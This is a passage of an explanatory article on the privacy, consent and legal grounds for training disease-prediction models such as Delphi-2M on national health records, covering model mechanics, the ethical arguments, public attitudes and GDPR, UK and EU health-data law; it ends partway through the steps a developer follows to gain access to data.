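# Privacy and consent when national health records train scientific AI

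## What national health records are and how models learn from them

National health records are the information a country's clinics, hospitals and public authorities keep about residents' health. Doctors and nurses record most of it to treat patients, and officials collect the rest to count things like cancers and deaths. Medical researchers have used these records for decades and have recently begun training AI on them. These health-record models learn from many patients' sequences of diagnoses, drugs, tests and visits, usually to predict what comes next.

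Training a model on health records is a secondary use of the data, meaning a purpose other than the care for which a doctor recorded them. In many countries, researchers may do this without asking each patient. People disagree about whether they should, and about how much a finished model might reveal about the patients whose records it was trained on. The answers to both questions depend partly on where the records came from.

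### Care records, registers and cohorts

Care records are the notes, prescriptions, test results and diagnosis codes that general practices and hospitals keep for their own work. They are very detailed, and some of the detail is specific to the place where it was recorded. Britain's Clinical Practice Research Datalink collects such records from more than 2,000 general practices, and Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) warn in *SurvivEHR* that workflows and payment rules shape what doctors enter. A model trained on these records therefore learns the habits of one health system as well as how diseases progress.

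Statutory registers record events that hospitals, doctors or laboratories must by law report to the state. Denmark's National Patient Registry has recorded hospital admissions nationwide since 1977 (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*). Researchers can link Danish registers using a personal identification number. Registers cover almost everyone, but they hold less about each person.

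A volunteer cohort is a group of people who have agreed to take part in long-term research and to let researchers link their official records to it. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people aged 37 to 73 between 2006 and 2010. It measured and questioned them, then added data from general practices, hospitals and the cancer and death registries. Our Future Health, a newer British cohort, has 1.9 million participants (Straub, 2026, *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants*). Volunteers are not typical of the population. UK Biobank's are whiter, richer, better educated and healthier than Britain as a whole.

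The source of the records matters as much for consent as for statistics. UK Biobank participants signed a form about research, but Danish hospital patients did not, and people who told a GP about their depression were seeking treatment.

### From a life to a row of codes

Anna, an invented patient born in 1958, has four diagnoses in her record. Each has a code from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which the World Health Organization publishes.

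| Age | Event | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Female | sex |
| 9 | Asthma | J45 |
| 51 | High blood pressure | I10 |
| 56 | Type 2 diabetes | E11 |
| 61 | Angina | I20 |

Software turns each line of a record into a token, the kind of unit from which a language model builds text, and orders the tokens by the person's age. The model that processes this sequence is usually a transformer, the design behind chatbots. At each position, it uses everything up to that point to score every code in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the score of the event that came next. Nobody needs to label the data, because the record already contains that event. After many passes over many people's records, the model has learned which illnesses tend to follow which, and at what age.

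A chatbot needs only the next word. A health-record model is more useful if it also gives the time, and Delphi-2M, the model that Shmatko and colleagues built, gets both from the same scores. It converts each score into a daily rate, λ, by taking its exponential. The chance that disease *j* is the next event is its share of all the rates:

P(*j*) = λ_*j* / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_*n*)

The average wait until the next event of any kind is 1 divided by the sum of the rates. Suppose that just after Anna's angina the rate for chronic ischaemic heart disease is 0.0003 a day, and all the rates add up to 0.002 a day. Then that disease has a 15 percent chance of coming next, and the average wait for the next event is 500 days. The chance that Anna gets this diagnosis within a year is 1 − exp(−0.0003 × 365.25), or about 10 percent. If her record shows that it did come next, the training penalty is −log(0.15),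 about 1.9. If the model had given it a 30 percent chance, the penalty would have been 1.2. A second penalty scores the predicted timing in the same way.

Long healthy stretches are a problem for this method. Anna's record has no events between the ages of 9 and 51, yet her risks change a great deal in that time. Shmatko and colleagues therefore add "no event" tokens at random to every record, one every five years on average, and each gives the model a new point from which to calculate risk.

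The model can also simulate Anna's future. It draws a next event at random according to the rates, adds it to her row and repeats until it has produced one possible future. To estimate her chance of a stroke before 70, a researcher generates many futures and calculates the share in which she has one by that age. Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) argue in *EveryQuery* that this is slow and works badly for rare events. An outcome with a 1 percent chance appears on average 0.2 times in 20 simulated futures, so most sets of 20 give an estimate of zero. Their own model takes the question as an input and estimates the answer directly, with about 580 times less computing.

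### Delphi-2M

Researchers working mainly in Germany, Britain and Denmark published Delphi-2M in *Nature* in September 2025. They trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants, 80 percent of the cohort, and tested it on the other 100,639. The model predicts 1,256 diagnoses and death. It takes sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking as inputs but does not predict them. It has 2.2 million parameters, very few compared with language models. The team tried many sizes and found that about 2 million worked best for this amount of data.

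The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random person with a condition above a random person without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On the held-back participants, Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases, and 0.97 for death. For predictions ten years ahead, the average fell to 0.70. It roughly matched the risk scores that doctors already use for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but for diabetes a single blood marker, HbA1c, did better. Simulating people's futures is harder. In simulations starting from age 60, about 17 percent of the diseases generated for the first year were correct, and under 14 percent twenty years on, compared with 12 to 13 percent using age and sex alone. Delphi-2M can rank people by risk and estimate the number of future cases in a population, but it is poor at predicting which diseases one person will get.

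For the Danish test, the team applied the finished model, without retraining, to registry data on 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80 at the start of 2016. The model received their diagnoses up to that date, and the team compared its predictions with what happened in 2017. The registries had no data on smoking, drinking or weight, so the model ran without them. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for UK Biobank participants in a test with the same one-year gap, so the loss in moving from one country to the other was small. The better-known figure of 0.76 comes from an easier task that includes events only weeks away.

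Delphi-2M may perform less well elsewhere. Sina's *Fabian Theis 团队新作* (2026), a Chinese account of a preprint on a rival model called RisQ, reports an AUC of about 0.54 for Delphi-2M on All of Us, an American cohort. That is barely better than chance, but there is reason for caution because RisQ's developers ran the comparison.

Some patterns Delphi-2M learned reflect how the data were collected more than disease. UK Biobank lacked hospital records for some participants and periods, so for diseases that only hospitals record, the model predicts rates about ten times higher in people who already have another hospital entry. Participants also had to be alive when they joined, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment, which skews the model's mortality estimates.

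Shmatko and colleagues report in their ethics statement that every UK Biobank participant gave written informed consent. For the Danish data, they instead cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and its Danish counterpart. They add that Denmark's law on ethics review does not apply to this kind of registry analysis.

### What the models are for

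Shmatko and colleagues suggest two main uses. Doctors might find people whose risk justifies screening before the usual age, and health authorities could add up individual predictions to estimate how much illness a region will have to treat in ten or twenty years. *Medical history predicts phenome-wide disease onset* (2025) covers 1,741 diseases in UK Biobank and proposes using such models to find the people most at risk when a new infection like COVID-19 arrives. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, trained a simulator on the records of one Tokyo hospital, with virtual clinical trials among the goals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) describes a model that combines health records with genetic data, partly to discover genes.

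Privacy is one reason to build these models, because researchers could in principle share invented health histories and keep the real ones private. Delphi-2M can generate such histories, and a version of the model trained only on 400,000 of them reached an AUC of 0.74. The team found that the invented histories resembled the training records no more closely than the records of participants held out of training did. That check did not test what someone could extract from the model itself.

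The models of 2026 are mostly bigger. SurvivEHR learned from 7.6 billion events in the records of 23 million British general-practice patients. On average it ranked the true next event in the top two of 263 possibilities, but beyond four steps ahead it did no better than ranking events by how common they are. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Epic, the American medical-records company, that has 4.3 billion parameters and draws on a database of more than 300 million patients. The model represents low-dose aspirin as three tokens and a numeric blood test as the name of the test plus one of 30 ranges. Births and deaths have their own tokens. England's Foresight model applied the same idea to NHS records.

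Researchers have also trained models on national registers. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes life2vec, a model that used registry data on six million Danes to predict mortality and other outcomes. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports on a model that was trained on about 19 million life sequences and then used to predict who would have a child.

Large datasets have not always made models much more accurate. Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026), in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*, used 13 years of Austrian hospital data on 7.4 million patients. Their model beat a standard score, which adds up a patient's existing conditions, by a median AUC of only 0.006. It did separate patients whom that score treats as alike: over five years, those it rated riskier had 132 to 183 fewer days before death or a second new type of illness. The benefit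 to weigh against the intrusion on privacy is the gain over simple tools, which is often modest.

### Who could still find Anna

Developers usually work with de-identified data, meaning records that lack names and other direct identifiers but may still be traceable to a person. Anna's table, for example, has no name, address or patient number, but a cousin who knows that she had asthma at nine and developed diabetes at 56 might pick her row out of a large file. European data protection law calls such data pseudonymised and generally treats them as personal data. It does not cover anonymous data, from which no person can be identified by any means reasonably likely to be used. US health privacy rules, by contrast, do not restrict data that meet their standard for de-identification, which matters for Epic's model.

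A trained model contains only parameters, not a table like Anna's. Whether it counts as anonymous depends on what an outsider can extract from it. In a membership inference attack, for instance, an outsider uses the model's outputs to try to tell whether a given person's data helped train it.

The controller of personal data is the body that decides why and how they are used, and it is legally responsible for them. Anna's general practice is normally the controller of her record there. If a national agency takes a copy for its own purposes, it becomes a controller too and must justify its use of that copy.

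Many controllers now refuse to send copies out. They bring researchers to a secure research environment, a controlled computing system where approved researchers analyse data they may not take away, and where staff check results before they leave. Denmark makes its registry data available only in this way. The usual rules for such environments are the Five Safes, which Felix Ritchie devised at Britain's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s:

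- Safe projects: the use is lawful, ethical and worthwhile.
- Safe people: the researchers have the training and can be trusted to follow the rules.
- Safe settings: the system prevents unauthorised access and copying.
- Safe data: the records carry no more identifying detail than the project needs.
- Safe outputs: nothing that leaves the environment reveals an individual.

The last rule was developed for tables and charts. A checker can see that a table cell counts only two patients and delete it. Nobody can inspect 2.2 million parameters that way, let alone 4.3 billion, so a model that leaves a secure environment needs a different kind of check.

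### Confidence, data protection and consent

The law and research ethics impose separate duties for privacy and consent, though arguments about health data often treat the two as one. A project can meet one duty while failing another.

The duty of confidentiality comes from the relationship between patient and doctor. Anna told her GP things on the understanding that the GP would keep them private. Under English common law, the GP may share them if Anna agrees, if a statute allows it, or if a strong public interest requires it. Doctors treat the duty as continuing after her death.

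Data protection law places duties on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how personal data are used. It applies whether or not the data are secret, though the GDPR covers only living people. A controller must have a lawful ground for using the data, tell people how it uses their data, use no more than the purpose requires and keep the data secure. Consent is one lawful ground, but public bodies often rely on others.

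The duty to obtain consent comes largely from research ethics and, in some fields such as drug trials, from statute. It requires researchers to explain a study and let people refuse, with exceptions that vary by country.

A hospital can have a lawful basis under data protection law for giving records to a model developer and still breach its patients' confidence. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to research, but UK Biobank must still protect their data. The researchers who tested Delphi-2M on Danish data worked under the GDPR and the confidentiality rules of Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, and did not rely on the consent of the 1.93 million people concerned.

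## The ethical arguments for and against asking patients

Some ethicists think that researchers need not ask patients before reusing their records. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, argue that people have a duty to contribute their records, that the risk to them is minimal, and that studying only those who agree distorts the results. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, rejects all three arguments. Both papers discuss research on records in general, so some of their premises need re-examining when the research produces a trained model.

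### The duty of easy rescue

The first argument starts from an example by the philosopher Peter Singer. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because the only harm to the passer-by is muddy clothes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues generalise this to say that a person ought to act when doing so burdens them little and benefits someone else greatly. They extend the principle to groups. If everyone could end a blood shortage by giving a few millilitres, everyone ought to give, even though one person's donation would make no difference.

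Applied to health records, the argument has four steps:

1. Research on records brings large benefits, such as discovering the side effects of statins.
2. Contributing a record costs a patient almost nothing, because the patient does nothing and the added risk of a privacy breach is tiny.
3. So each patient ought to contribute.
4. Society may enforce a duty this cheap without asking, as it does with taxes, jury service and quarantine.

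Ploug objects to the principle itself. Singer's duty is to prevent harm, while Porsdam Mann and colleagues write about benefits of any kind. Ploug points out that, on their wording, a person ought to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child happily bathing if the price is trivial. Ploug finds a duty to prevent harm more plausible but doubts that it covers research, because a study may find nothing new, its findings may never reach patients, and people could prevent more harm by giving blood or donating to famine relief.

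The comparison with famine relief is weak, because contributing a record takes no money or time and a person can do it and still give to famine relief. The doubt about benefits is stronger, because some health-record models barely improve on simple scores. A developer who relies on the easy-rescue argument therefore has to show that the particular model will do much good.

Ploug also considers the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's narrower account of the duty. On this account, people must rescue accident victims they come across when nobody else can help. They also have a wider duty to help others, but may choose whom to help and how. The state can take over some of that wider duty and collect taxes for it. Ploug argues that it may not collect records in the same way, because a record, unlike money, reveals something about the person it comes from. A record also contributes directly to a particular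 result, whereas money can pay for anything, so the person who contributes a record is more responsible for the result.

That last point is weaker for larger datasets. In a model trained on 23 million patients, one record affects the result about as little as one person's taxes affect a hospital. But a health record is personal in a way that tax money is not.

### Whether reuse harms anyone

Porsdam Mann and colleagues use a US government list of breaches that each affected at least 500 people to estimate the privacy risk. Between the end of 2009 and April 2016, healthcare providers lost control of about 68,700 records a year, equal to 0.02 percent of the population. The yearly chance of injury in a road accident was about 0.7 percent. Only some breaches lead to harm, and only some involve research. Refusing to share a record for research also offers little protection, since the record stays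 on the clinic's computers.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the estimate very rough. It excludes companies that manage data or supply record systems, on the grounds that they do not carry out health research, but these companies accounted for most of the lost records. Counting every breach on the list gives about 0.33 percent a year. The reason for excluding these companies is also weaker now, because Epic, which supplies record systems, trains a model on patient data itself.

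They say that data on rare diseases, mental health or reproductive care, and fully identifiable data, can raise the risk of reuse above minimal, and that researchers should then reduce the risk or seek consent where practicable. They also want public funds to compensate anyone harmed by a breach, without proof of fault. Everyone's full records include those of people with rare diseases and psychiatric histories, so training a model on them does not automatically count as low-risk by this test.

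Ploug adds harms that de-identification does not remove. Studies he cites found that 12 to 15 percent of patients withhold information from health staff because of privacy worries, which can worsen both their care and the records that researchers use. Research can also stigmatise a group without identifying anyone in it. Ploug's example is a study estimating that a body mass index between 30 and 40 adds about €1,400 a year to a person's healthcare costs. Such a figure could encourage hostility towards obese people, or demands that they pay for their own treatment.

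Stigma is a harm, but it is a poor reason to require individual consent. Findings about obesity can stigmatize obese people who refused to take part as much as those who agreed. Ploug answers that people who can refuse can also press researchers to redesign a study, but an ethics committee that includes patients could do that more directly.

### When only the willing are studied

Consent bias arises when the people who agree to a study differ from those who do not, and the difference distorts the results. A review of 17 studies, cited by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, found that the two groups differed in age, sex, race, education, income and health, but in no consistent direction. When Hamburg's cancer registry had to start asking for consent, registrations fell by 70 percent and research using the registry stopped.

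de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of what happens when researchers ask. Only one compared the two methods directly. Australian researchers randomly divided 1,129 mothers into two groups and sought to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Of the mothers who had to opt in, 21 percent did. Of those who had to object, 95.6 percent stayed in. Few of the mothers missing from the first group had strong objections, since under 5 percent of the second group refused.

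The share of patients who agree also depends on how researchers ask. Across the opt-in studies, about 86 percent of people agreed when someone asked them in conversation, compared with 57 percent by post.

Leaving out patients who have not consented can make a model's predictions less accurate. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, 13 percent of patients without consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3 percent of those who had consented. The registry could not separate patients who refused from patients nobody had asked. A model trained only on the patients who consented would underestimate how dangerous breast cancer is.

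Ploug replies that an unrepresentative sample does not always give a wrong answer, and that statisticians can partly correct for it. He also argues that bias cannot create a duty to take part and is at most a reason to enforce a duty that already exists. The usual size of the bias is disputed. *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* (2026) repeats the view that researchers often overstate it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that nobody can know its size, because the outcomes of people who refuse are not observed.

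Delphi-2M, which learned from volunteers, ranked the Danish population by risk almost as well as it ranked volunteers. But a model can rank people correctly and still get the size of everyone's risk wrong, so bias matters more to a health authority forecasting how many beds it will need than to a doctor choosing whom to screen first.

The bias argument is also much stronger against opt-in than against opt-out. An opt-out system keeps about 95 percent of records, so anyone who wants to stop patients from refusing needs another argument.

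### Control where no harm follows

Suppose a receptionist at Anna's practice reads her record out of curiosity, tells nobody and soon forgets it. Anna is no worse off, but most people would think the receptionist had wronged her. People have an interest in deciding who sees their information and what others do with it, whether or not harm follows. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) make a similar point in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* about the UK Biobank data that sellers advertised online in April 2026, arguing that participants can lose control and feel betrayed even if nobody misuses the data.

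The comparison with the receptionist is imperfect, because nobody needs to read Anna's row to train a model on it. But she does lose her say over what it is used for. She might object to helping a company she distrusts, or to a product she thinks is wrong. Ploug argues that only she can weigh such things, because an ethics committee does not know her values. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that autonomy matters but give it less weight when the information already exists, the risk is minimal and other people's health is at stake. The two sides agree on most of the facts here but disagree about how much a harmless loss of control should count.

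### Contextual integrity and the GP record

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a surgery or a bank, and that a use violates privacy when it breaks those norms. This test does not rest on harm or consent alone, and it does not equate privacy with secrecy. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because that is where the information should go.

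*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five features. One of these, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is one such condition, and others include confidentiality and legal compulsion.

| Feature | Anna's GP refers her to a cardiologist | Anna's GP record trains a model |
|---|---|---|
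| Subject | Anna, as a patient | Anna, as one of millions |
| Sender | Her GP | The practice or a national agency |
| Recipient | A doctor who will treat her | Developers |
| Information | What the cardiologist needs | Her whole coded history |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her care | Under legal authority, or unless she objects |

Training AI on health records changes almost everything about how patients' information is shared, so it breaks the norms of the consulting room. Nissenbaum sees this as a presumption against the new use, which a good enough case can overcome. The analyst asks who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the use serves the purposes of healthcare. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may pass information to public health officials against a patient's wishes to contain disease. A model that helps the health service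 find cancers earlier could be justified on similar grounds. The same model would probably not be justified if an insurer used it to set prices. It would also not be justified if fear of it made patients stop confiding in their GPs.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that a theory built on existing norms cannot condemn a bad practice once it has become normal. Nissenbaum's three questions partly answer this objection, because an analyst can apply them to old practices too. It is harder to establish what the norm is. Researchers might call their long use of medical records an established practice. But Understanding Patient Data (2026), a British organisation that studies attitudes to health data, cites a 2023 survey of 7,100 people in which 61 percent said they knew very little or nothing about how the NHS uses data. If most patients have not heard of a practice, they can hardly expect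 it when they see a doctor.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) points out that even when symptoms and prescriptions are shared acceptably, using a model to infer something new from them can create an unacceptable flow of information. A health-record model might suggest that a person is likely to develop dementia, although that person has told nobody about any symptoms and was never in the training data. Checking how the training records were shared would not settle whether that inference is acceptable.

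### What a person decides under each kind of consent

| Arrangement | What Anna decides | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Whether her record goes into one described study | How to run that study |
| Broad consent | Whether to support a wide class of research | Which studies take place, including kinds nobody had thought of |
| Dynamic consent | Her preferences, which she can change online | Which choices the system offers |
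| Opt-out | Whether to object, if she knows that she can | Everything else |

Specific consent gives patients the most control, but it is hard to apply to AI models because developers cannot list everything a model will later do. Broad consent avoids this problem by not requiring such a list. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a patient who agrees to diabetes research without foreseeing that their data could be used in algorithms for unrelated conditions or in commercial products. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, 90 percent of people gave broad consent and 79 percent gave specific consent, though the studies differed in many other ways.

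Dynamic consent lets people change their minds, which is useful for a database that researchers use repeatedly. It is less useful once a model has been trained, because a new preference then affects only later models. Ploug prefers a related system, meta consent, in which people choose in advance how they want to be asked. For example, someone could give broad consent for university research but require companies to ask each time they want to use their record.

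An opt-out is not really a form of consent, because silence can express agreement only when a person knows about the choice and understands it. About a quarter of respondents to Understanding Patient Data's polls said they had opted out of sharing health data, but the official rate for England's national opt-out was 5.7 percent in June 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because there are several ways to opt out, but the gap suggests that many people do not know what they have decided. An opt-out therefore needs a justification other than consent, such as easy rescue or public benefit, and the right to object then protects those who feel strongly.

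### Whether training a model is different

Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, compare AI training with the case of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells researchers took without consent in 1951 and have grown ever since. They write about companies that train chatbots on therapy transcripts, and they want patients to have a separate, explicit opt-in for training and to take leading roles in governance. They regard therapy transcripts as distinct from routine care data, so their demand does not automatically extend to a register of diagnosis codes, though their reasons are still relevant to one.

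One reason to ask patients is that a model lasts and may retain details about individuals. Published findings last too, but they are usually averages over many people. Inoue and Viberg Johansson note that removing one person's influence after training can be technically difficult. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, add that deletion would not give that person any say over how the model behaves.

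Models are easy to copy and sell. Delphi-2M's parameters would fit in a file of about nine megabytes. A buyer can also adapt a model to tasks that nobody mentioned to patients, whereas a study usually answers the question its researchers set. This adaptability increases the possible benefits too, since one model can help with hundreds of diseases.

The people who supply the data may not benefit from it. Larrauri and colleagues warn that some communities may be the last to get the products their data helped create. Adebamowo and colleagues describe small hospitals that contribute records and labour to a shared model but have little influence over its use or revenue. Some people may also face greater privacy risks than others.

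Training is not a wholly new moral category, since other research products, such as Lacks's cells, share some of these features. The main difference is how long the damage can still be limited. If a conventional study turns out to have weak permission, the data holder can cut off access, but that remedy is largely gone once developers have released a model. The easy-rescue argument requires the burden on patients to stay small, and developers cannot promise that if they cannot recall the model.

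### What the public thinks

In May 2026 Understanding Patient Data polled 1,279 people in the UK about the use of their health data. 40 percent were comfortable with it, 49 percent said it depends on the situation, and 11 percent were not comfortable. The organization combines the first two groups when it reports that 89 percent are comfortable. The most common worry was that the wrong people would get access (44 percent), and 30 percent were concerned about companies. The share who were confident that the NHS has strong protections fell from 58 percent in July 2025 to 52 percent.

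Support also depends on who is involved. Forty-six percent supported the NHS working with universities on patient data, and 35 percent supported it working with technology companies. Support for AI tools that free up doctors' and nurses' time was also 35 percent. That question was about using AI in clinics, so it is only indirect evidence of views on training AI.

Smaller studies have asked about training more directly. In *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (2025), participants supported training stroke-prediction models on large de-identified datasets under an opt-out, as long as researchers were open about it and gave people a fair chance to refuse. Most participants had personal experience of stroke or knew someone affected, so they may be more favourable than the general public. British focus groups in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence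 research* (2026) also set conditions, including clear benefit to patients and strict control of access.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope that explaining research will persuade people to support it, and they cite a review in which attitudes improved after explanation. But Understanding Patient Data finds that people who opt out know more about how the NHS uses data than people who do not. Better information may therefore increase both support and refusals. Bad publicity does not always reduce support. Of the fewer than 400 respondents who remembered the stories about UK Biobank, 43 percent said the coverage had made them more supportive of using patient data, and 24 percent said it had made them less supportive.

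These figures do not settle the moral argument, because majority support is a good reason to run a programme but is not consent from the 11 percent who object.

### Oversight after access

Consent and ethics review mostly happen before researchers get the data. Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue that oversight should continue afterwards. They say data holders should require reports on how the data is used, keep audit logs, check what leaves the system and suspend access when something goes wrong. Routine projects would get quick approval, while riskier ones, which may include model training, would get closer scrutiny.

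Adebamowo and colleagues explain why early approval can mislead. A reviewer sees a valid consent form or a complete access log and concludes that a new use is acceptable, though neither document covers that question. For example, officials may justifiably compile a vaccination register without consent to control disease, but that does not justify using it for immigration enforcement.

They would therefore require a fresh review when a use changes in kind, such as when data go into something hard to reverse or a public body passes them to a private one. Developers would write a page or two on the weakest part of their case. In an invented example, five hospitals train a sepsis model together without moving any records. Privacy seems well protected, but the hospitals define sepsis differently and the smaller ones have little say. The reviewers approve only staged development, on condition that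 each hospital checks its labels and has a seat in the network's governance.

Both papers propose these measures, but neither reports a trial of them. Audit logs and suspensions control access to records, but they can't control copies of a model that has already left the system. The closest scrutiny would therefore have to come before training starts, and again before anyone releases the model.

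## Legal grounds for using records without individual consent

Researchers in Europe can often lawfully train a model on patients' records without their consent. The GDPR, which the European Union adopted in 2016 and Britain kept in its own version after Brexit, relaxes some rules for scientific research but requires safeguards. National law often adds conditions.

### Four questions under the GDPR

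Suppose a university wants to train a health-record model on what Anna's hospital recorded while treating her. It has to answer four questions.

| Question | Rule | The university's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a lawful basis? | Article 6 lists six, including consent, a task in the public interest and legitimate interests | A task in the public interest |
| Is there a condition for health data? | Article 9 bans the use of health data unless one of its listed conditions applies | Scientific research, Article 9(2)(j) |
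| Are there safeguards? | Article 89 requires them for all research | Coded patient numbers, only the fields it needs, a secure research environment |
| May data from care serve research? | Article 5 treats research as compatible with the original purpose | Yes, with those safeguards |

A company would usually rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis, which means weighing its own interest against the patient's. Its use of health data must also meet a condition in Article 9 of the GDPR. The research condition requires a supporting EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned, so the rules can differ between countries. Member states may also add their own conditions, and in 2018 Ireland made explicit consent the normal requirement for health research.

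The safeguards centre on data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. GDPR.eu's *Art. 89 GDPR Safeguards and derogations relating to processing for archiving purposes* gives pseudonymisation as one possible measure. Researchers who can reach their goal without identifiable data must do so. Developers of health-record models will usually argue that they need identifiable data, because the model learns from the order and timing of each person's illnesses, and that sequence could identify someone like Anna.

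The fourth rule saves researchers the most work. A controller reusing data normally has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, but the law presumes that research is compatible. This presumption covers only the change of purpose, so the university still needs a legal condition for using health data.

Patients also have weaker rights over records used for research. *How GDPR changes the rules for research*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that organisations with proper safeguards may override later objections and requests for erasure. They may refuse erasure if it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A developer would struggle to meet that test before training, when one record among millions makes almost no difference, but would have a stronger case after training, when one person's influence is hard to remove.

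### Why a signed form may not be data protection consent

Anna may have given three kinds of consent. Consent to treatment allows a doctor to examine or operate on her. Consent to a study allows researchers to enrol her. Consent under data protection law is a lawful basis for using her data, and it has stricter rules. She must give it freely and for a specific purpose, and be able to withdraw it at any time.

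*How do the RAS provisions affect the principles and grounds for processing?* (2026), draft guidance on research, archiving and statistics (RAS) from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, advises researchers that this third kind of consent is usually the wrong legal basis. If a participant withdraws consent, the organisation must immediately stop using the data or anonymise them, with no exemption for research. An organisation that could not do this must choose another basis. The regulator also doubts that people consent freely when a public body has power over them.

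A participant who signed a consent form can therefore leave a study and still have their data kept in it. The ICO's *What are the exemptions for research?* (2026) gives the example of a drug company that relies on legitimate interests to process trial data, although everyone in the trial agreed to take part. If a participant leaves and asks the company to erase their data, it may refuse because deleting the data could skew the results.

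Researchers who follow this advice avoid promising a withdrawal that they cannot deliver once they have trained a model. But few people who sign a form will know whether leaving the study also removes their data, so researchers should tell them beforehand.

### Britain's 2025 Act and the draft guidance

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR. It defines scientific research broadly, as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, regardless of who funds it or whether it has a commercial aim. The University of East Anglia's law school notes that the law previously explained the term only in a recital, an introductory passage without legal force.

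The Act also allows a form of broad consent. Since 5 February 2026, people have been able to give valid data protection consent to an area of research when researchers cannot yet fully identify their purposes. The request must meet the ethical standards of the field and, where the purposes allow, people must be able to consent to only part of the research.

Whether an organisation can reuse personal data for research without asking again depends largely on whether it first collected the data on the basis of consent. The official explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) confirm that research with safeguards counts as compatible with the original purpose. This rule does not apply to data collected on the basis of consent, so an app that obtained consent for another purpose must generally ask its users again before using their data for research. A GP practice that never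 relied on consent does not need to ask its patients, at least under data protection law. The distinction respects what the app's users agreed to, but gives less say to patients who were never asked.

Under another change, a controller can rely on a public task only if the task is its own. A technology company working with the health service therefore cannot rely on the health service's task and would need another basis, such as legitimate interests.

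An organisation that reuses its own data for research also need not inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort. Under the draft guidance, organisations should weigh the effort against the possible effect on people, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. They should still publish the information, for example on a website, and assess the risks. A developer with millions of records will easily show that informing everyone would take great effort, so many patients could learn about a national model only by looking for it.

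The ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026) proposes four criteria for scientific research. The work should aim to improve the whole field, follow a systematic method, tackle a problem whose answer experts could not know in advance, and produce knowledge that others could use. A project like Delphi-2M would probably meet these criteria. A supplier that adapts a finished model for one hospital might not, because the ICO counts customisation alone as evidence against research unless nobody knows whether it can work.

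Health research must also be in the public interest. It must not be likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and organisations may not use the data to make decisions about the people concerned, except in approved medical research. This last condition is awkward for a national model, since doctors might later use it on the same patients whose records trained it. One example that the regulator accepts as research suggests the condition is somewhat flexible. In it, a face-recognition company studies why its software works badly for some groups and uses the findings only to train the software to make better decisions in future.

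The guidance is still a draft. Its consultation closed on 5 May 2026, and on 24 August the regulator opened another on anonymisation in research. The law firm Burges Salmon noted then that the broader guidance was still under review. Doctors' duty of confidentiality also applies, and England has its own opt-out.

### The European Health Data Space

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, a common system for using health data across the EU. Its rules on secondary use require each country to set up at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use the data. Hospitals, registries, biobanks and most health companies will have to supply data when that authority asks.

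The European Health Data Space regulation puts the holder of the records under a legal obligation to supply them, and it gives the access body a public task. The researcher or company must show its own lawful basis, usually a public task or legitimate interests. The regulation provides the safeguards that the GDPR requires for health data. Under Recital 52, countries may no longer require consent for secondary use within this system, but they may still adopt stricter measures for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps.

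Access bodies may grant access for six purposes. Three of these, public health, policymaking and official statistics, are open only to public bodies. The others are teaching, improving care and scientific research, and Article 53 lists "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" under research. Private companies may do the research, but it must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals.

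Article 54 bans anyone, even with a permit, from using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, set insurance premiums or loan terms, choose whom to hire, or advertise. The British draft is looser on insurance. It accepts that a life insurer may reuse its customers' information for mortality research that will help shape future prices.

To train a model, a developer would go through these steps:

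1. It applies to an access body, explaining the purpose, the expected benefit, the data it needs and its safeguards. One application can cover several countries.
2. It justifies any need for pseudonymised data, since the access body must otherwise provide anonymous data.
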